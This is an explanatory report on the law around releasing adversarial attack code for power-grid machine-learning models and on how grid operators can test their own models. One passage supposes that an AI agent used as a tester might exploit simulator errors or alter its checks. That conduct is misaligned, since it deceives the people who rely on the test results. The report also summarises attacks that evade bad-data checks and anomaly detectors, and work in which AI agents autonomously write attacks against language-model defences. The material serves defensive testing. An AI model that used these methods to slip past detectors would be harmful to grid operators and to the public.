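### Which laws apply to whom

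Most of the relevant laws bind either the supplier or the researcher, and few were written with adversarial attacks in mind.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Would it cover research code? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Suppliers | No; publishing code does not in itself create a duty to report |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers, and operators that build their own high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No, though they will need attacks to test with |
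| European, German and British hacking-tool offences | Researchers and anyone else who supplies the code | Usually not, if they mean it for testing |
| US protection of critical electric infrastructure information | Federal agencies, and researchers who have agreed to keep it secret | Only if it contains protected information |
| Export controls on intrusion software | Anyone who sends controlled software or know-how abroad | Probably not if it is public; less clear if it is shared privately |

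### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a reporting platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported the platform as live three days after the duties began.

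The Act counts a flaw as "actively exploited" only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it in a system without the owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). Attacking a model on a laboratory computer doesn't meet that test, and neither does publishing the code. The reporting duty begins if an attacker then uses the code and the manufacturer finds out.

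Researchers who release code without selling a product are not manufacturers and so normally have no reporting duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the duties apply to open-source software stewards to the extent that they take part in developing products. Stewards are organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a packaged testing tool could be a steward, but it would have to report attacks that exploit flaws in the tool itself, not every attack that someone carries out with it.

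A company that sells load-forecasting software is a manufacturer under the Act. It is unsettled whether a weakness in the trained model counts as a vulnerability "contained in" the product, particularly if the customer trained the model. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and this could plausibly include a weakness in a model. But the deadline for the final report depends on when a corrective measure becomes available, and for a model it may be impossible to tell when that has happened.

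A forecasting model that a grid company builds only for itself is probably outside these duties, because nobody has put it on the market. The company may still have to report an attack under NIS2, which requires many electricity companies to give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. That duty depends on how much disruption the incident causes or could cause, whatever the attacker's method.

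### The AI Act's robustness requirement

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial attacks. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must, "where appropriate", address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

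This rule does not yet apply to power grids. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining a model on new data would not obviously count as a significant design change, so an old forecaster or detector might remain exempt for years.

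Many grid models may never come within it. Software that helps run the electricity supply counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on draft guidelines:

| Grid use | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting imbalances over 15-minute intervals | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
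| Monitoring grid networks for cyberattacks | No | It serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the systems that control the grid |
| Warning the control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |

Load forecasters and intrusion detectors, which researchers have attacked repeatedly, would therefore fall outside the only rule that mentions such attacks. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the rule also applies only if the operator's government has designated it a "critical entity".

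Some of the distinctions in the Commission's draft guidelines are hard to follow. The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and then the electricity supply, yet it finds no direct link to harm. Another example treats anomaly detection as low-risk if a human operator checks the results, although the system in the high-risk example also supports a person's decision. The Commission opened the draft for comment before the July amendment, which states that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. It is not yet clear how the final guidelines will reconcile these points.

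It is also unclear whether agents that switch power lines count as safety components. An agent that only recommends actions resembles the examples the Commission excludes. One that opened breakers itself to prevent an overload would more plausibly qualify, but none of the published examples covers that case.

Where Article 15 does apply, it doesn't specify how large a change a model must withstand or how often an attack may succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to natural changes in data from robustness to deliberate ones. A model could do well in tests with unusual weather, and its supplier would still know almost nothing about how it handles deliberate changes. Somebody has to attack a model to show that it resists adversarial inputs, so the rule should increase demand for good attack code even though it doesn't require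 anyone to publish any.

The July amendment also specifies what suppliers must tell others. If an operator turns a general forecasting product into a high-risk system, the original supplier must pass on its known limitations and failure modes and provide access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers may not use the product that way. Companies that supply tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what help they will give, but people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A researcher who released an attack library under such a licence would therefore not have to support a vendor that tested with it.

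A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The conditions include showing that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires, but how much adversarial testing this takes is also unsettled.

### Offences of making or supplying hacking tools

Criminal law matters most to the researcher. The provisions below are given as they stood in 2025. Germany and Britain have both considered changes to protect people who look for security flaws, so anyone releasing code should check whether the provisions are still current.

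Article 7 of the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who make or distribute certain programs. The program must be designed or adapted primarily for an offence such as illegal access or data interference, and the person supplying it must act without right and intend it to be used for such an offence. According to the directive's preamble, the intent requirement protects people who make security-testing tools. Research code that lowers a forecasting model's accuracy on a public dataset would almost certainly be lawful under this test.

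Section 202c of the German Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for preparing computer crimes, including by making or spreading programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Security specialists feared that this included their ordinary tools, and some complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court rejected the complaints because the law did not cover what the complainants were doing. It held that a program's developer must have intended a criminal use, not merely made something suitable for one, and that this intention must be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or advertising. The law therefore generally does not cover tools with both lawful and unlawful uses. It is less clear whether it covers someone who posts real malware for anyone to download, knowing that some people will misuse it.

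British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program intending that somebody will use it for a computer crime, or believing that this is likely, even without wishing to cause harm. Guidance for prosecutors suggests asking whether the developer made the program solely for crime, whether it is widely available through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. These questions favour a packaged tool with many users. New research code has no record of lawful use, so its documentation and where the researcher posts it would matter more.

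Statements about expected misuse could also count as evidence of belief. Reid Wightman said in 2012 that he expected somebody to misuse the controller exploits he had helped write. A researcher in Britain who said the same would not automatically be guilty, because expecting one misuse among thousands of downloads is different from believing that a given copy is likely to be used in a crime. How a court would apply "likely" to a public download is unsettled. Researchers should still discuss misuse openly, as conferences ask them to, but they would be wise to also record their defensive purpose and the steps they took to reduce harm.

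These offences also presuppose a later computer crime. Falsifying a grid's measurements is clearly such a crime, and code that calculates the false values might help someone commit it. A sticker that makes a car miss a stop sign is harder to classify, because nobody breaks into the car's computer. Putting up the sticker may well be a traffic offence, but it is doubtful whether the file used to print it counts as a hacking tool.

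### Protected information about the American grid

Section 215A of the US Federal Power Act protects "critical electric infrastructure information". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) or the Department of Energy can apply this label to information that a federal agency has produced or received about important grid equipment. Public authorities may not then release the information under freedom-of-information laws. FERC's rules cover engineering details and vulnerabilities that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that gives only the equipment's location.

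The section does not make it an offence to publish attack code. A program that runs on a standard 14-bus or 118-bus test grid contains nothing that FERC has labelled as protected. However, researchers who obtain a detailed model of a real grid from FERC must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They could break it by releasing the model with their code, and perhaps by releasing an adversary trained on that model, since the adversary's choices reveal which lines matter most. Whether a trained adversary counts as protected information appears to be unsettled.

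The law can also make disclosure easier. A researcher or operator who reports a weakness to FERC can ask for a label that keeps the report from being released through public-records requests. The protection lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it.

### Export controls

About forty countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which added controls related to "intrusion software" in 2013. The term means software that evades monitoring or defeats protection on a device, and that also takes data, alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls cover the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. The EU applies them through its 2021 dual-use regulation, and the United States through its own export rules.

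Security researchers objected that the original wording could stop them from reporting flaws to foreign vendors. In 2017 the countries exempted know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to an attack. The European rules also exempt software and know-how in the public domain, and the American rules exclude most published software. The United States also has a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, with limits on some foreign governments and on users the exporter has reason to suspect.

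Most code for adversarial attacks probably falls outside these controls. A program that calculates which temperatures to falsify doesn't break into anything or alter data on another device. A tool that generates malware that can change live measurements without triggering an intrusion detector would come much closer to meeting the definition.

For code that meets the definition, gated release can create more legal work than full publication. Code that only approved people may have, and may not pass on, is no longer in the public domain. The disclosure exemption may help when the recipient is an operator that will repair its own model, because it applies to know-how sent to those responsible for fixing a flaw. It is less certain to cover a consultant abroad who only wants to test clients' systems, and it does not mention the controlled software itself. A researcher should therefore ask the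 university's export-control office before sending a packaged tool to forty grid companies in a dozen countries, even though posting the same tool on a public website might never require this step.

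## Testing a grid operator's own models with released code

An operator that has obtained attack code, from a public website or under an agreement, still has to adapt it to test its own models. There is no published operator test to follow, so the procedure below combines the joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies with methods that researchers have used on simulated grids.

### The procedure in order

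1. List the models, the decisions each one feeds, and what happens when it is wrong. Some models come inside purchased equipment, so CISA advises operators to make suppliers disclose what AI their products contain and where it runs.
2. Choose attacks that match the access an intruder could gain. Somebody who breaks into one substation can alter its readings but not those of the whole grid.
3. Run the code on a computer with no connection to the internet or to live systems, because downloaded attack code may itself contain malware. CISA recommends pushing data out of the operational network to AI systems, so that they need no lasting access to it. A test computer can get its data the same way. It will end up holding a copy of the model, details of the grid and a working attack, so it also needs protection from intruders.
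4. Check that the code reproduces its published result, then adapt it to a copy of the operator's model connected to a simulator or testbed.
5. Reject altered inputs that break physical laws, and pass the rest through the operator's existing data checks.
6. Measure what happens to the grid as well as to the model's accuracy.
7. Fix the weakness, test again with a new attack, and share the result with the supplier and other operators.

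For a company with four kinds of model, the first two steps might produce a list like this:

| Model | Decision it feeds | First attack to try | Harm to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Which power stations to start | False temperatures from the weather service | Too little reserve, or needless cost |
| State estimator | Voltage control | False readings from a limited set of meters | Needless switching, voltages outside their limits |
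| Intrusion detector | Whether staff investigate | False measurements designed to evade it | Disconnected lines with no alarm |
| Switching agent | Which lines to connect | Loss of a few chosen lines | Overloads and blackouts |

Steps 5 and 6 can greatly change the result. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 altered inputs and 900 mislead the model. Of those, 300 pass the data checks, and 40 of these make the equipment do something harmful. The attack's success rate is 90% if the tester counts every input that misleads the model, 30% if the input must also pass the data checks, and 4% if it must also cause a harmful action. Even 4% may be serious, because a model that runs every 15 minutes would cause about four harmful actions a day if every input were altered.

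### Example 1: estimating voltages on a distribution grid

A distribution grid carries electricity from large substations to homes and businesses, and usually has few sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023) describes attacks on a neural network that estimates voltages where there are no sensors. The test system was a modified version of a standard grid with 33 main buses, with demand data from American apartments. The model took 210 readings and estimated the voltages at 27 buses that had no voltage sensor.

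The attacker in this study doesn't know the model but can read and change every measurement and see the model's estimates. Such an attacker would have to work from inside the utility's data centre, as a dishonest employee or an intruder. The attacker uses the measurements and estimates to train a substitute model, then builds the attack against the substitute.

Afrin and Ardakanian tried the fast gradient sign method and a stealthier version tuned to the bad-data check. They limited the changes to the readings so that the check missed at least 95% of the altered sets. They then simulated a day of voltage control with a tap changer, a device that raises or lowers a transformer's output voltage in steps. A violation is a voltage more than 5% from its normal value.

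| | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Stealthier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations that the estimates missed | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| Normal voltages wrongly reported as violations | 0% | 24% | 27% |
| Needless tap changes in the simulated day | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Violations that the attack caused that day | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The two attacks produced similar numbers of false alarms, but the first would only wear out the tap changer, while the second also pushed voltages outside their limits. A tester who looked only at false alarms would have missed this difference.

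The size of the model's error is also an unreliable guide to how often it misjudges whether a voltage is within limits. The stealthier attack caused a larger average error when the attacker used a copy of the target model than when the attacker used a simple substitute network. But the model's estimates correctly classified 40% of voltages as inside or outside the limits with the copy, compared with 36% with the substitute. An estimate can be far from the true voltage and still fall on the correct side of the limit.

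The damage also depended on the substitute. With the four that Afrin and Ardakanian tried, the stealthier attack left between 36% and 71% of voltages correctly classified. They used the least damaging of the four for the day of voltage control, so the 74 tap changes may understate the danger. However, they had set the size of the attack's changes to evade the bad-data check with that substitute, and the others might have triggered more alarms.

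Their bad-data check was probably also easier to evade than an operator's would be. Such checks normally compare the gap between a reading and its estimated value with the meter's expected error, but this one compared the gap with how much the reading varies over a day. Household demand varies by far more than a good meter's error, so the check would let larger gaps pass. An operator repeating the test should use its own check.

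An attack that escapes the check on 95% of readings may still be noticed if it lasts all day. The simulated attack ran for 23 hours, or 92 quarter-hour readings, so a 5% detection rate would produce four or five alarms. In the simulation, the controller responded to an alarm by reusing the last good estimate, and nobody investigated. A real control room could treat repeated alarms as a warning if normal data rarely triggered them.

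A result like this would show an operator that its bad-data check can't protect the model on its own. Limiting how often the tap changer may move would be an easy extra protection, though it could also delay necessary changes. The operator should then repeat the attack with control of only a few meters, a case that Afrin and Ardakanian left for later work.

Building the simulator may be the hardest part. Afrin and Ardakanian note that most distribution systems have no electrical model of the network available, which is one reason for using machine learning there. Without an electrical model, it is also hard to test how the machine-learning model's mistakes would affect the network.

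### Example 2: a detector that guards protective relays

A protective relay disconnects a line when it measures a fault, such as a current that is too high. In *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems*, Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues (2024) attacked a system designed to detect false current measurements sent to a relay. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar signals badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

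The test system was a standard benchmark in which four lines and three substations connect a power plant to the rest of the grid. Khaw and colleagues first tried two ordinary attacks, changing the settings of a measuring device and injecting false high currents. Without a detector, both attacks disconnected a line. The detector caught every such attack and raised no false alarms.

In the next test, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The attack starts from an example signal and adjusts it until the detector accepts it, while keeping the current high enough to trigger the relay. The attack evaded the detector every time. The starting signal could come from a simulated fault on a much smaller and quite different power system, so the attacker didn't need recordings from the target substation.

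Khaw and colleagues' attack failed when they started from normal measurements that they had simply scaled up, so a tester who uses the wrong starting signal may wrongly conclude that the detector is secure. They also had to adjust the attack because short stretches of signal that escaped detection individually could contain telltale jumps once joined together. A tester who checks only separate stretches may therefore exaggerate the danger.

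Khaw and colleagues write that well-known methods such as the fast gradient sign method are ineffective in smart grids, but Afrin and Ardakanian's results show that this is too general. The results probably differ because a false fault has to look genuine and trigger the relay, while an attack on a state estimator only has to make the estimate wrong. An operator therefore can't rely on a general ranking of attacks to choose its tests.

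An operator would need to fill some gaps in the study. Khaw and colleagues don't report how many attempts the 100% figure covers. They designed the evasive signals to exceed the relay's threshold, but they report only the evasion and no simulation in which those signals disconnected the line. Their data are confidential, so an outside tester could not reproduce the published result before testing an operator's own models.

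A perfect score against ordinary attacks is little evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Khaw and colleagues recommend keeping the model and details of the substation confidential. They did not test an attacker without access to the model, so it is unclear how much confidentiality would help.

Khaw and colleagues consider another fix, encryption, too slow for communication at this level. They also warn that adversarial training may not work without changes, because it usually relies on labelled examples and this detector learns without labels. An operator could try comparing the current at one end of the line with an independent measurement at the other, then test whether the attack could falsify both.

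### Faulty code and weak attacks

Old code often fails to run, both in grid research, as Sánchez and colleagues found, and in the wider field. To build the benchmark AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues collected 211 papers on defences against adversarial examples, all with public code, but could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

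Code that runs but works badly is more dangerous, because testers may not notice. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image-recognition models. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Mutua and colleagues and Broda-Milian and colleagues used against grid and building models. Those studies used other attacks, so their results may be sound, but a tester shouldn't assume that a well-known package implements every attack well.

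Even a correct attack may be too weak. A test can only show that a model is at least as vulnerable as the best attack revealed:

$$\text{true worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \min_{a\,\in\,\text{attacks tried}} \text{accuracy under attack } a$$

Adding a better attack can lower the right-hand side, and the tester never knows by how much.

The best-known demonstration is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which examined thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the papers proposing these defences had tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues designed a better attack for each one and lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. They used existing techniques and had access to the defences' code, so they were in much the same position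 as a grid operator testing its own models.

One of the defences had seemed likely to withstand attack, and Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right. But they found that the original attack included objectives that did not help it succeed. A simpler attack reduced one version's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

In another case, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that a paper reported success rates of 8.5% and over 32% for two variants of a standard attack. The variants usually perform within a few percentage points of each other, so the team read the code and found that it omitted a normal step of the attack. The defence's designers told them the omission was intentional. An attack built for this defence reduced accuracy on one set of images to zero without the defence detecting anything.

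These defences were for academic image models, so the numbers don't apply to power grids, but the lesson about method does. Tramèr and colleagues recommend using earlier attacks only as a "sanity check", because somebody can always design a weak defence that stops one particular attack. A grid model that withstands released code has passed only that check and may still fail against other attacks.

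A tester can catch many faulty or weak attacks with a few comparisons. The attack should do more damage than random input changes of the same size, and it should succeed almost always when the tester allows very large changes. Giving it more steps or starting points should not make it worse. If they still improve the attack noticeably, the tester stopped too early.

### Whether software can do the attacking

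Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time, had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to defences that detect altered inputs, as many grid models do.

More recent work supports their warning about fixed tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises language-model tests that reuse old collections of attacks or run generic attack software with little computing power. Human experts found successful attacks where existing automated ones had failed. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that poor evaluations have held back progress even on simple problems such as small changes to images.

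Unlike AutoAttack, AI agents can read a defence and write a new attack for it. In the conference version of AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues report that their agents together broke 87% of simplified defences and 37% of defences in original research code. One newer model alone broke 30% of the defences in research code, more than twice as many as an older model that did almost as well on the simplified ones. An agent's score on simplified defences is therefore a poor guide to how well it will attack an operator's software.

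In *Claudini* (March 2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed, wrote and tested attacks on language models, without human help during the process. Their best attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The researchers released the attacks and argue that this kind of automated research should become the minimum standard for testing a defence.

It therefore seems that adaptive attacks can now be automated against language models and, to some extent, image models. Nobody appears to have shown this for grid models, where an agent would need a reliable simulator. An agent whose only goal is to lower the model's accuracy may find readings that are impossible on a real grid, or exploit an error in the simulator. The tester should run the physical and data checks in separate software that the agent can't change.

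### Fixing the weakness and testing again

Retraining the model is only one possible fix, and it can be counterproductive if the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that researchers had combined with adversarial training. The combination kept 32% accuracy under their attack, while adversarial training alone kept over 40%. They think the attack used in training was too weak. Similarly, training Pan and colleagues' switching agent on random attacks gave it no protection against a learned one.

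CISA recommends safeguards that do not depend on the model being right. Operators should be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should limit how far AI can control equipment without a person involved. Staff should learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as readings from a separate voltage or temperature sensor. A tester can include these safeguards in the simulation and count how often they prevent harm. Staff can also practise switching to conventional or manual control, since CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it.

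After each fix, the tester needs a new attack aimed at the repaired system. Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, had AI agents take turns writing attacks and defences for a self-driving system and a walking robot. Over eight rounds, the defending agents found repairs that let the machines complete their tasks again, but the repairs did not give lasting protection against later attacks. The same could well happen with a grid model, so passing a single retest is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

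Operators should also repeat the tests when the model or grid changes. CISA advises regular validation because models can become less accurate as conditions drift from their training data. Retraining a forecasting model may also remove an old weakness or introduce a new one, and earlier test results wouldn't reveal either change.

### What a sound test report contains

Another engineer should be able to repeat the test from the report and judge how hard the tester tried to break the model. It should record:

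- the version of the model, the attack code and every change to that code;
- what the attacker could read, change and know, and how much each input could move;
- whether the code reproduced its published result, and how it compared with random changes;
- how many altered inputs misled the model, passed the data checks and caused harm on the simulated grid;
- the worst result as well as the average, and the attacks that failed;
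- the fix, the result of the new attack and any harm to normal performance.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source testing framework that runs several kinds of attack and reports the worst result. On leading image models, the gap between average and worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points.

When every attack in a test fails, the strength of that result depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing in all of 100 independent attempts, so a report of no successes is compatible with a success rate of about 3%. An attack that the tester never tried could succeed much more often.

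The full report would be useful to an intruder, so the operator should restrict access to it. Other companies mainly need to know the type of model, the access the attacker was assumed to have, the harm found and the fix that worked. The supplier needs enough detail to reproduce the problem. CISA wants suppliers, in turn, to tell operators if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

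### Released code compared with the alternatives

An operator can start with general toolkits instead of code from a research paper. Toolkits such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit contain ready-made attacks or help run them. Talluri's framework adds checks for whether a model resists an attack only because it makes the attack's calculations unreliable. Talluri tested these checks on standard image models, so an operator would have to find out whether they work on its own models.

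| Option | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Released research code | The attack may already fit grid data | It is often broken or tied to one simulator |
| General toolkit | Many attacks, quick to start | It lacks grid physics and the operator's data checks |
| Hired testers | They can design an attack for this model | They are expensive, and few know both machine learning and power grids |
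| Shared test range | Several companies can split the cost of realistic equipment | Its grid may differ from the operator's own |
| AI agent | It can try many new attacks cheaply | It may exploit errors in the simulator |

A toolkit is a sensible first step for testing a load forecaster, since standard gradient attacks suit it and the tester needs only past data to begin. Released research code is more useful for testing a state estimator or switching agent, where the attack has to work with a grid simulator. For a detector that guards protective relays, Khaw and colleagues' results suggest that neither may be enough without someone who understands both the relay and the model.

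A hired tester can work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement, while a shared range may require the operator to take its model and grid data elsewhere. CISA regards network diagrams and other engineering records as highly valuable to attackers, and these records stay useful for years. An operator can reduce the risk by testing the method on a standard grid at the range, then repeating the test in-house with its own data.

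Small distribution companies may be unable to afford this testing alone. If several of them buy the same forecasting software, the supplier could maintain one test environment and run the attacks on each customer's trained model. The companies would still need an outside tester occasionally, because the supplier has a commercial interest in a good result and may choose attacks that its product already withstands.
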